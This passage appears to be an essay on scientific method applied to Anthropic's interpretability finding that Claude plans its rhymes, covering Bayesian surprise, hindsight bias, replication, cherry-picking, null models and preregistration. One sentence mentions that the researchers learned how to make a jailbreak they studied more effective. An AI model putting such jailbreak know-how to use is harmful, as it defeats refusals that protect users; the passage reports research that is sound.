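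Itti and Baldi therefore define surprise as a change of belief. *Bayesian surprise* is the distance between what an observer believed before seeing the data D and what the observer believes afterwards. For a set of rival hypotheses H, it is

surprise = Σ P(H | D) × log₂ [P(H | D) / P(H)]

Surprise can be measured in a unit called a "wow". One wow corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a hypothesis, and data that change no beliefs score zero. The same data can score differently for different people, or for one person at different times.

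Some software now uses this measure to look for discoveries. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks a language model whether a hypothesis is true, tests it on data, and then asks again. The system uses the size of the shift in the answers to guide its search for further hypotheses. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) objects that the system measures each shift from a fixed starting belief, so it counts variations on an old discovery as new ones. Similarly, once the team had found planning in one couplet, finding it in the next should have surprised them much less, so the poems shouldn't each be counted as a new surprise.

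### What a low prior changes

In the example of the two laboratories, Bayes' rule multiplied each laboratory's prior odds by the same factor, the *likelihood ratio* P(D | planning) / P(D | improvisation). The ratio of 20 used here and the priors below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the couplet.

Someone who gave planning a 10% chance starts with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20/29, or about 69%. Someone who gave it a 50% chance starts with even odds and ends at 20 to 1, or about 95%.

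| Prior for planning | Probability after the result | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 1.4 wows |
| 50% | 95% | 0.7 wows |
| 90% | 99.4% | 0.1 wows |

The most surprised person in the table is also the least convinced at the end. All three saw the same evidence, and the likelihood ratio fully measures its strength. A low prior only means that more evidence is needed, so the sceptic would need a ratio of 180 to get from 10% to the same 95%.

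A surprising result probably feels like stronger evidence because people confuse two improbabilities. A result that would be very unlikely *if the model improvised* is strong evidence against improvisation, because that probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Someone might also think a result unlikely *because they doubted that models plan*, but their doubt doesn't make the evidence stronger. Batson's surprise could be a clue to the first improbability, since it suggests that an expert wouldn't expect an improvising model to have "rabbit" active at the line break. But anyone can work that out from the definition of improvisation.

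A researcher might also have been surprised by how well the tools worked. Someone who suspected that Claude planned its rhymes, but doubted that the transcoder would pick up the plan, would have been startled to see it so clearly in a graph. That surprise would hardly count as evidence against improvisation.

### Reporting the opposite of what one expected

The Anthropic team's expectation that the model improvised its rhymes can't change what the data imply, but it might make the team's report of the data more trustworthy. Dellsén points out that researchers have a motive to bend data towards a result they have predicted. If the team bent its analysis of the couplet, it probably bent it towards improvisation. It reported planning, so bias is an unlikely explanation for the report.

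More made-up figures show how much this could matter. Say that a fair reading of the graphs finds an early candidate in 50% of planned lines and 2.5% of improvised ones, which gives the ratio of 20. A team hoping for planning might also see a candidate in a tenth of the graphs that don't show one. It would then report planning for 55% of planned lines and about 12% of improvised ones, and the ratio would fall to about 4.5. A reader who initially gave planning a 10% chance would end at 33% instead of 69%.

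A team hoping for improvisation might instead explain away a tenth of the candidates it saw. It would then report planning for 45% of planned lines and 2.25% of improvised ones, so the ratio would still be 20. Expecting the opposite result therefore usefully protects the evidence from one kind of damage, but doesn't make it stronger than a neutral team's evidence.

The value of the researchers' surprise as evidence depends on whether they had a motive to resist the planning result, and there are several reasons to doubt that they had much of one.

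The expectation may have been mild. When a reader challenged the team after publication, one of the researchers replied that they hadn't doubted that models plan in general. They had "various hypotheses", and planning in poetry "wasn't obviously the best one until we saw the evidence". The reply is weaker than Batson's "completely wrong", and it may be a little defensive, since the reader had just called the team's expectation shocking. But a team with several hypotheses has little reason to interpret a graph in favour of one of them. The argument also works only if the person who read the graph held the expectation, and that person was apparently Batson's colleague, not Batson.

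A more serious problem is that researchers can expect one result and want another. The shopkeeper is believable because praising a rival costs money. Anthropic had nothing to lose by reporting that Claude plans its rhymes, and it put the finding near the top of its public announcement. A finding that the model picks its rhyme at the end of the line would have made a much duller headline. One sceptical commenter complained that phrases like "it plans ahead" generate hype by linking AI to real thinking. The complaint is unfair to the experiments but right about which result was more rewarding to publish. Scientists' incentives aren't entirely one-sided, however. Respondents to a survey about reputation expected a researcher with exciting results to be more celebrated than one with reproducible results, but thought the second more likely to get and keep a job.

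The researchers' incentives also changed during the study. Until someone noticed "rabbit" at the line break, the team had no planning result to protect. Afterwards it had a striking hypothesis that every validation experiment could confirm or refute, and it chose the steering strengths and layers in that second period. The researchers' surprise therefore helps rule out wishful thinking in the first reading of the graph, but not in the interventions, which are the stronger evidence. The interventions have a different safeguard, because they changed the words Claude wrote, and a researcher can easily tell whether it wrote "habit" or "rabbit".

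Surprise can also prompt researchers to check their results. The same reply to the reader described an earlier Anthropic project in which the team found features for the word "the" in particular contexts. The researchers first took these for a sign of a bug, and only later understood why a model would have them. A result that survives a search for bugs deserves more trust than one accepted because it looked right. But scientists don't always react to surprise by checking. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, notes that psychologists have found people ignoring results that conflict with their hypotheses in some studies and concentrating on unexpected results in others. Lindsey and colleagues don't describe any special search for errors after "rabbit" appeared, so it's hard to credit them with any check beyond the interventions.

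The researchers' surprise adds a little support for the finding. It gives readers slightly less reason to worry that the team imagined the early candidates because it hoped to find them.

### How surprising findings fare when others repeat them

Psychology has the best-known data on whether surprising results hold up. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals, using the original materials where available and fixing the analysis plans beforehand. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a positive effect, 35 (36%) produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction when repeated. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as first reported, about 89 should have done so.

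The project also rated how surprising each original effect was. In the published version, the correlation between surprisingness and successful replication was −0.24, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If the studies had split evenly into surprising and unsurprising ones, that correlation would mean that about 24% of the surprising effects and about 48% of the others replicated.

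This is a real difference if it's accurate, but with 97 studies the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.42. Surprising effects also did worse on the project's four other measures of reproducibility, though only slightly on some. The accepted manuscript describes the effects as "relatively small and not observed consistently across indicators". The final article says more directly that surprising effects were less reproducible.

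Bayes' rule predicts this pattern even if every researcher is honest. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. That result makes an effect 94% likely to be real if it had a 50% chance beforehand, but only 64% likely if it had a 10% chance. So among claims with equally strong evidence, the surprising ones are more often false alarms. Stronger evidence can make up for this, and in the same project it seemed to matter more than surprise did. Of the original studies with a p-value below 0.001, 20 of 32 replicated, compared with 2 of 11 with a p-value above 0.04.

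One project repeated 21 social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, and had researchers forecast the results in surveys and betting markets. Thirteen experiments replicated, and the researchers predicted fairly well which ones would. So informed people's sense of what is plausible is some evidence of whether a finding will hold up, although the forecasters could also see how strong the original evidence was. Ordinary readers also seem to treat surprise as a reason for doubt. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, had 112 online workers read about four psychology studies. For all four, people who found the result more surprising tended to think it less likely to replicate, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.47.

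These numbers apply only loosely to the couplet. In the psychology data, surprise is a rating of the claim and doesn't show whether the original researchers expected a different result. It therefore helps estimate the claim's prior probability, but doesn't support the idea that unexpected results are more honest. Many of the psychology studies also looked for modest average differences between groups of people, where chance can easily produce a false positive. Suppressing a feature in Claude took "rabbit" from 81% to 2%, and chance explains very little of that drop. The risk of error in the poem study comes from the tools and from choices about how to use them, and the psychology data can't show how large that risk is.

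### "How is this surprising, like, at all?"

Many readers of the finding weren't surprised. One online commenter on Batson's remark thought it obvious that a model would work out the whole sentence before producing the next word. Another agreed and compared it to freestyle rap, in which a performer thinks of rhyming words and then builds lines that lead to them. A reader who challenged the team found it "shocking" that the team hadn't expected planning, because language models since GPT-2 (2019) had written better verse than seemed possible without it.

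All of these people already knew the answer. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) with short accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some participants read only the account and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Others made the same estimates after also reading a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Different groups read different endings, so most were told something false.

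English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and endings. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 11 percentage points. Hearing an outcome had about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of two. It also changed which facts seemed important. People found the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" highly relevant if they thought the British had won, and much less relevant if they thought the Gurkhas had.

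Fischhoff concedes that learning an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who had seen several identical wars should think a Gurkha victory more likely in the next one after hearing of another. Likewise, readers of the couplet study should now think rhyme planning is more common than they did before. Their mistake would be to think they would have said so before reading it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they overestimated what they would have known.

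*On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) reports the same effect for scientific results. Participants read about a study's design. Those who learned the result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to replicate, than those who had to imagine it as one possibility. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when participants had to explain how the study could have come out the other way.

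Attempts to replicate this research have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 1977 work, in its entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which would put the average person in one group above about 66% of the other. For the 1975 paper, FORRT's entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. Munnich and colleagues also found little hindsight bias about research results, either in their online workers or in 166 psychology students. They suspect their procedure removed it, because everyone had to explain an alternative outcome before giving a rating.

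Anyone who finds rhyme planning obvious can imagine that Anthropic had instead reported two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, which met at the word "rabbit". Many readers would have called that obvious too, since the model is trained to produce one token at a time and does addition in much the same way. Rhyme planning wasn't obvious if the alternative would have seemed just as obvious. Warning readers about hindsight bias probably won't help. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, reports that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people to reconstruct their earlier point of view might.

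Still, hindsight bias doesn't show that the unimpressed readers were wrong. If it doubles the odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's participants, someone who would have given planning a 50% chance now feels that it was 67% likely, which is well short of obvious. Some of these readers may really have expected planning, and the comparison with rap gives a reason to expect it that was available before the result. The argument from GPT-2's verse is weaker, because a model that improvises can also rhyme well.

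The researchers also described their expectations after they knew the result. Fischhoff (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied how people remember the probabilities they once gave to future events. People who know the outcome typically remember their predictions as closer to it than they were. This bias can't explain why most of the team's statements suggest they didn't expect the model to plan its rhymes.

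But there may be an opposite bias. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported that people may exaggerate how little they expected a very surprising event. Mark and Mellor, in *We don't expect it happened*, dispute this, partly because the participants had rated a product's quality, a kind of judgement that hindsight research doesn't usually measure. Ofir and Mazursky later defended the idea that strong surprise can remove or reverse hindsight bias, in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* They argued that surprise reminds people how far the outcome was from what they had thought.

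*Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense* (2003) offers a way to reconcile the two effects. Unexpected outcomes make people look for an explanation. If they find one, the outcome seems more predictable in retrospect, and if they don't, hindsight bias may shrink or reverse. The Anthropic team did find an explanation: Ameisen could say afterwards why planning helps a model predict poems, and the researcher who replied to the reader remarked that mechanisms often seem obvious in hindsight. On this account, the team is more likely to remember too little surprise than too much, although the wish to tell a good story in an interview would have the opposite effect.

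Neither bias can be measured, because none of the researchers has stated what probability they gave to planning beforehand. A researcher who gave it a 10% chance and one who gave it 40% could both truthfully say they had guessed wrong. But if the evidence favored planning with a likelihood ratio of 20, the first would have changed their mind by about 1.4 wows and the second by about 0.9.

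## Opportunistic discovery and the choice of cases

The Anthropic researchers came across the model's planning while looking for improvisation, then changed course to pursue it. An *opportunistic discovery* is a finding that researchers meet while looking for something else and pursue because it looks promising. The label describes how they came to the finding and doesn't imply that it is true or false. But this way of working does raise a worry about selection, because researchers who pursue whatever looks promising will sometimes pursue a fluke.

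### Luck, exploration and opportunity

Serendipity is the everyday idea closest to opportunistic discovery. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, collected 118 examples, starting from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton. He sorted them by whether the researchers were looking for something in particular and by what kind of problem they ended up solving.

| Search | Problem solved | Example |
|---|---|---|
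| Targeted | A different one | Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria and found that yeast extract without living cells still ferments sugar |
| Targeted | The original one, by an unexpected route | Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Untargeted | One that already existed | Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, from what became saccharine |
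| Untargeted | One that nobody had posed yet | Benedictus dropped a flask whose fragments held together, and later saw a use for this in car windows |

The couplet finding is closest to Goodyear's case, because the team wanted to know how Claude rhymes and found out. Unlike Goodyear, who succeeded by accident, the team used a method that worked as intended, and only the answer was unexpected. Yaqub argues that serendipity requires a contrast with what theory led people to expect, and the couplet finding has that. But it involved no accidents like the spills and forgotten culture dishes in his examples, so calling it serendipity probably exaggerates the role of luck. Opportunism requires only that researchers notice something promising and decide to follow it.

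Exploratory experimentation is a way of working that may or may not lead to a discovery. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, uses the term for experiments not driven by a specific theory, which are typical of periods when scientists lack a theory or even the concepts to build one. His cases include early research on electromagnetism. As Elliott (2007) summarises them in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, the experimenters systematically varied the conditions, looked for if-then regularities and often had to revise their concepts. Richard Burian described something similar in the work of the biologist Jean Brachet, who studied nucleic acids in cells with many techniques. Laura Franklin added a modern version, in which an instrument measures thousands of things at once, so a biologist can learn something useful without knowing in advance what to look for or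 where.

The team could compute an attribution graph without first choosing to examine the word "rabbit" or the line break, because the graph draws on all the active features at every token.

Elliott contrasts exploration with experiments designed to decide between a few specific hypotheses, such as Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl's on how DNA replicates. The Anthropic team also had a specific hypothesis, but it began with a general-purpose instrument. Elliott's classification allows this combination, since a theory can serve as what he calls a "starting point or foil" for exploration, which researchers use to find out where the theory goes wrong. The team's hypothesis that the model improvised its rhymes was such a foil, at least in hindsight.

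The graph was exploratory, the decision to pursue "rabbit" was opportunistic, and the interventions tested a hypothesis. Even the label "opportunistic" depends on how broadly one describes the team's aim. The team didn't find the improvisation that the paper says it was looking for, but if its aim was to learn how Claude rhymes, it found what it was looking for.

### The case for looking before guessing

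Lindsey and colleagues defend this way of working by arguing that neural networks learn with little supervision and may develop mechanisms that nobody anticipates. They therefore wanted a "microscope" that requires as few assumptions as possible and lets researchers "potentially be surprised by what we see". They also think this approach suits a young field that is still searching for the right concepts, and they compare it to biology, where descriptive work preceded many conceptual advances. Steinle gives a similar account of when scientists explore.

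They also suggest that researchers who already have a hypothesis may be able to test it with simpler tools, such as a linear probe, a classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. But they expect that thinking of the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that it will get harder as models become more capable. To find planned rhymes with probes, researchers might have to collect many poems written by the model and train classifiers to predict the last word of each line before the model writes it. Few people would do this unless they already suspected planning.

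This is partly an argument about cost. With guessing and probing,

total cost ≈ number of guesses × cost of testing each guess

If a researcher tests one guess a week and the tenth is right, the work takes ten weeks. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but then, when the method works, a researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph within a couple of hours.

Lindsey and colleagues concede that researchers don't need to guess everything. A computer can try a probe on every token and layer, so it could have found the line break without anyone suspecting it. Someone would still have had to think of looking for a particular last word, but that idea was not so far-fetched in early 2025. Their better examples of unexpected findings are finer details, such as the route from "rabbit" through features for comparisons. In the jailbreak they studied, they didn't expect features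 for starting a new sentence to help the model refuse. Once they knew this, they could make the jailbreak more effective.

Their most persuasive point about the couplet is that people who look for one mechanism and find it may not look for another. A team that tested for improvisation with probes at the last word would probably have found information about both rhyme and sense there, since a model that plans may well have both. The team could then have concluded that its hypothesis was confirmed without examining the line break.

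The tools used to study the model make few assumptions, but using the transcoder means assuming that features are useful units for describing what a model computes, and the graphs hold attention fixed. Researchers using these tools are unlikely to come across a mechanism that doesn't consist of features. They also choose which prompts to examine. The defence of this approach concerns how to find good hypotheses, and it leaves open how far to believe them.

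### Whether the hypothesis has to come first

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, set out the usual case for confirmatory research before arguing against it. In a confirmatory test, researchers plan the test and fix the hypothesis before they see any results, whereas an exploratory test is unplanned and the results may have influenced the hypothesis. Supporters of preregistration, such as the psychologists Brian Nosek and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, object that a result that suggested a hypothesis can't also count as a test of it. Preregistration lets outsiders verify that the hypothesis came before the results. Without it, they can't easily tell, so supporters say they should treat exploratory results as more tentative. Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote in 2012 that exploratory studies "cannot be presented as strong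 evidence in favor of a particular claim".

Rubin and Donkin accept that it is circular to test a hypothesis with the same result that suggested it, but they argue that readers can detect this without knowing when the hypothesis was formed. A reader can check which results the argument for the hypothesis relies on. In their view, a result from a different test can still be used to test the hypothesis.

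They give the example of a researcher who preregisters a comparison of men's and women's self-esteem on a five-question scale. The scale turns out to be unreliable, probably because the researcher worded one question badly. Dropping that question is an unplanned decision based on the data, but it gives a better comparison than the registered plan, and the decision doesn't depend on whether men or women scored higher.

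They also think exploration has its own advantages. Researchers who have publicly committed to a plan may cling to it, though Rubin and Donkin admit that the evidence for this comes from research on people in general, not on scientists. Readers may also credit a theory for a researcher's lucky guess. And unplanned tests can lead to a better explanation that nobody had considered. They conclude only that some exploratory tests are more compelling than some confirmatory ones. *exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022), a statistician's blog post prompted by their article, disputes that the two kinds of method are opposed.

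The poem study is a good example for Rubin and Donkin because its interventions produced new results, which is stronger than using the same data to answer a second question. The team also finished with a better explanation than it started with. It could still have done so under preregistration, but preregistering the study wouldn't have given it the idea.

Their reply is weaker on selection. Reading the argument for a hypothesis can expose circular reasoning, but it can't reveal how many other prompts and ideas the researchers tried and dropped. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem for explanations that describe how a different input would have changed a model's output. Even with a lot of transparency, outsiders may be unable to tell cherry-picking from ordinary variation. Reproducing the result doesn't rule out cherry-picking,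 because researchers can use a reproducible procedure and still leave out the cases that didn't suit them. The paper therefore recommends rules that bind researchers before they begin. Attribution graphs are a different kind of explanation, but a reader of one graph has much the same difficulty detecting cherry-picking.

### Forty prompts

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are "success cases" and "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the examples as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context.

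Selecting cases weakens a claim that something exists much less than a claim about how often it occurs. Someone who searches a thousand beaches and finds one meteorite has still found a meteorite. But the search also turns up many ordinary rocks, some of which look like meteorites, so it matters how well the finder can tell them apart.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a team traces 40 prompts, and that each has a 5% chance of producing a striking but spurious pattern. The chance of at least one is

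1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A team that published its most striking graph without further checks could easily publish a fluke. Now suppose that the team also runs an intervention on each striking pattern, and that a spurious one has only a 5% chance of surviving. The chance that a given prompt produces a false discovery falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance of at least one among the 40 is

1 − 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 10%

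This is why the interventions on the couplet matter much more than the number of graphs behind it. With these figures, the team should expect about 0.1 false discoveries, but the chance that a published case is false also depends on how many real mechanisms there are to find. If ten of the prompts contain real mechanisms and eight of those survive testing, about 1% of the surviving cases are false. If the team can expect only 0.8 real discoveries, the share rises to about 11%.

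The protection against spurious patterns depends on the graph and the intervention failing independently. It is weaker if a flaw that produces a spurious pattern in the graph also helps that pattern pass the intervention test.

| Chance that a spurious pattern survives the intervention | Chance of at least one false discovery in 40 prompts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100%, or no intervention | 87% |

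In the poem study, the graph and the steering may not be independent checks, because they share a transcoder. If the "rabbit" feature responded to something other than rabbits, researchers would misread the graph, and steering the feature might still change the output in a way that seemed to confirm their reading. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" makes this less likely for the couplet, but researchers could still miss the error if the pattern were vaguer.

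Tuning the intervention also weakens the test. If a team tries five settings, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work on a spurious pattern, it has a 23% chance of at least one apparent success. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about whether models' explanations reflect the real causes of their answers, warns against a version of this, in which researchers bias a test by choosing a layer where a pilot intervention had a large effect. Lindsey and colleagues often chose the layer this way, but they chose the token, the line break, from the graph, so that choice is less open to the objection.

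The 40 prompts may not be independent either. If they are all couplets, a single flaw in the transcoder could create the same false pattern in many of them. The chance of seeing at least one false pattern would then be lower than 87%, but any that appeared would look more convincing because it would recur across prompts. Repeating an experiment on more poems with the same transcoder therefore protects against chance but not against flaws in the transcoder.

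Nobody outside Anthropic can replace these figures with actual ones. Lindsey and colleagues report that failed interventions were uncommon, which could mean that most of their patterns were real or that the interventions were easy to pass. A list of every prompt they traced, noting which graphs made sense and which interventions failed, would help readers estimate how many patterns were real and how easy the interventions were to pass.

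### If the model had improvised

The team might not have published its finding so prominently if the graph had shown improvisation. Separate paths for sense and rhyme would still have been worth reporting, but they would have matched the researchers' expectations and been the paper's second example of parallel paths, after the section on addition.

According to a 1963 article in *Science*, which Yaqub quotes, the experimenters who discovered nuclear fission had asked whether irradiating uranium produces radium. Either answer would have been important, but fission was more significant. The discovery of rhyme planning similarly attracted more attention than the expected answer would have.

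Such a preference doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence about the carrot couplet. Let s be the chance that the team publishes a planning result once it has one. If s doesn't depend on whether the result is correct, it cancels out of the likelihood ratio:

[s × P(result | planning)] / [s × P(result | improvisation)] = P(result | planning) / P(result | improvisation)

A reader can therefore treat the published result much as the team could, provided that the team examined only this couplet. The worked example applies if the team examined many couplets and published the best one.

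The preference does more harm to general conclusions about models. Suppose researchers study 20 models, ten that plan their rhymes and ten that improvise, and identify all of them correctly. If they publish 80% of the planning results and 20% of the improvisation results, readers will find eight papers on planning and two on improvisation. Although every paper is accurate, readers will conclude that 80% of models plan.

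The bias has been milder here than it could have been. Lindsey and colleagues disclosed, although only in a footnote, that about half of their poems showed no planned word. Other researchers have since published a case in which Gemma-2-2B improvised its completion of the same carrot line. Now that planning is well known, examples of improvisation are newsworthy, which gives researchers some reason to publish them.

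### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for them, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The researchers tested a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that it distinguished positive from negative ones. Both a simple correlation analysis and a probe appeared to find such signs. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders, which are related to Anthropic's transcoder,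 found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the false correlations in the BERT example. Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same network equally well, and this problem is harder to fix. Networks often contain redundant paths that can each produce the same behaviour, so an experiment can show that one path works without showing that the model relies on it.

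The paper recommends testing an explanation against a *null model*, a version of the system in which the supposed mechanism can't be present. A completely randomised Claude would be little use because it couldn't write a couplet, but the paper also suggests nulls that take less work and are more selective, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer. For the couplet, steering with 20 random directions at the line break would be enough for a basic test. If none affected the ending as much as the "rabbit" direction did, the p-value would be 1/21, or just under 5%.

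Other recent papers also address this problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares features with synthetic decoys (knockoffs) to limit the share of false positives. In its example, a researcher could report 129 features for a task and expect no more than about 10% to be false. The method needs labelled data for the task, so it suits a study of many poems better than a single graph. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate and warns that relying on a single unstable circuit can make people overconfident, including about a model's safety.

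Better statistics would not remove every assumption. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It audited ten interpretability papers and then the abstracts of more, and found no sections devoted to those assumptions, though it chose the first ten deliberately and doesn't present them as representative. It also points out that steering can show that a feature has an effect without showing that the feature is a basic unit of the model's computation. By that standard, the couplet experiments support the claim that Claude's "rabbit" feature influences the line, but not the claim that Claude itself divides up its options the way the transcoder does.

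These criticisms apply more to some stages of the poem study than to others. The *Dead Salmons* paper exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption can cover the first graph, but not the interventions, which Lindsey and colleagues used to confirm a hypothesis. It would have been reasonable to ask for a null model and a measure of uncertainty for the interventions.

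Stricter tests can also lead to surprising findings. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, the researchers set numerical thresholds before their analysis so that they couldn't quietly weaken a claim that fell short. They credit the thresholds with three of their most useful results, because clear failures forced them to look for better explanations. One result was that, near the end of training, a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions tended to rank them in the reverse of their measured order. Lindsey and colleagues are right that open-ended tools can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but a definite prediction can also do this when it fails.

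## Later studies that fixed their predictions first

The Anthropic team guessed wrongly that Claude improvises its rhymes, but it published no dated record of that guess. Outsiders therefore can't check how firmly the team held that view, which limits what they can learn from the failed prediction. Preregistration or a survey of forecasts would have provided a record. The published result gave other researchers a specific claim to test, and four studies published in 2026 looked for the same kind of planning in other models.

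### Recording an expectation in advance

Researchers usually preregister a study by posting their analysis plan to an independent registry, which preserves it and lets others find it (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, *The Preregistration Revolution*, 2017). A dated plan guards against hindsight bias as well as dishonesty.

Preregistration allows exploration. Nosek and colleagues say that science often advances through unexpected discoveries, and that registering a plan makes clear which claims came before the data. In their ideal cycle, researchers explore their results, turn the most interesting explanations into predictions, and register them before the next experiment.

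Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that people use "preregistration" for different things. A team can register a prediction, an analysis plan, or both. Registering a prediction makes a theory falsifiable, and registering an analysis plan limits the risk of false positives.

A registered prediction for the poem study might have read: "In most couplets, separate paths for rhyme and sense will meet at the last word, and no candidate word will be active at the line break." Registering it would have settled whether the team had predicted improvisation, only started by looking for it, or set out to demonstrate it.

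An analysis plan would have helped more, and the team could have written one after seeing that graph but before steering the model. The plan could have fixed the number of poems, the rule for choosing layers, and whether a line ending in "hare" counts as a success for "rabbit". It could also have included what Nosek and colleagues call a decision tree, which sets out in advance what to do at each stage. For example, the team might have committed to setting the "rabbit" feature to zero first, suppressing it more strongly only if the ending stayed the same, and reporting every step. Readers would then have learned how much the line depended on the feature at roughly its normal strength.

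Preregistration works only if someone compares the plan with the published paper. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome measure, omissions nobody would have known about without the plans. They also concede that there is not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes findings more reproducible. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require preregistration. A plan for the couplet experiment would mainly have shown how much freedom the team had in choosing its settings.

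### Asking other people to guess

A preregistration records what one team expects. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, propose collecting forecasts from many people before a study begins. Scientists often judge a result by how surprising it is, but have no systematic record of what the field believed beforehand. Forecasts would let them compare the result with the average expert prediction. DellaVigna and colleagues expect this to help with null results, which are hard to publish but become interesting if most experts had predicted an effect. They also hope forecasters will improve with practice.

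The three economists built a website for this, the Social Science Prediction Platform. *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, in Behavioral Scientist, explains that researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other people predict the results. *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports that the platform had collected more than 53,000 forecasts by July 2025, 34,000 of which could be compared with results.

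In earlier work by DellaVigna and Pope, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 ways of motivating people to do a task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

Suppose Anthropic had asked 30 interpretability researchers how likely Claude was to have a candidate rhyme active at the line break. An average of 10% would have shown that the finding surprised the field, and an average of 60% would have shown that it surprised mainly the team. The readers who later called rhyme planning obvious could have been among those 30, with their answers on file. Individual answers would also have allowed scoring. A common penalty for giving probability p to something that then happens is

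(1 − p)²

which is 0.81 for a forecast of 10% and 0.36 for a forecast of 40%. One couplet can't show which forecaster has better judgement, but a few dozen such questions could.

To collect forecasts for this study, though, the team would have had to name planning as a possibility before seeing any sign of it. Researchers also can't write a survey question about a mechanism that nobody has imagined, such as the route from "rabbit" to "like".

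### A study that set out to show planning

After March 2025, researchers no longer had to come up with the idea that a language model might plan its rhymes. Anyone could predict that changing another model's internal state at the line break would change the rhyme, and that the words leading up to it would change to fit.

In January 2026, Maar and colleagues published tests of 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a different rhyme at the last word of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. They conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism". But steering at that word may just change the sound the model has to match, which would change the rhyme even if the model were improvising.

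In a second, more informative test, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the models' second lines, hid the first line, and asked the models to fill in the gap. Every model supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. The lines therefore led towards their rhymes to some degree, which they wouldn't do if the models had written them without regard for rhyme. This doesn't require a plan for the whole line. In one example, steering changed the ending "every trick" to "sun and rain", and a model wouldn't need to prepare a phrase like that more than a few words ahead. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads (individual units of the attention mechanism) accounted for most of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually made a difference only towards the end of the line.

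This study's researchers publicly recorded what they expected. In an application for about $600 of computing costs on Manifund, a website for funding research projects, they wrote that their goal was "to show that LLMs are doing implicit planning in poetry". The page lists the metrics, the models and the 20 pairs of rhyme families, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. For instance, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models on the list don't appear in the paper. Manifund shows only relative dates for its comments. These place the proposal before about November 2025, and so before the paper, but they don't show which results the researchers already had.

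The proposal says that the researchers had already found steering to work well. Neel Nanda, a co-author, commented on the page that planning was "a great result to show rigourously", as if the answer were already known. The proposal is good evidence of what the researchers wanted to find, but weaker evidence of what they predicted. Unlike the Anthropic team, they reported the result they had hoped for, so the usual worry about bias applies more strongly.

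### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

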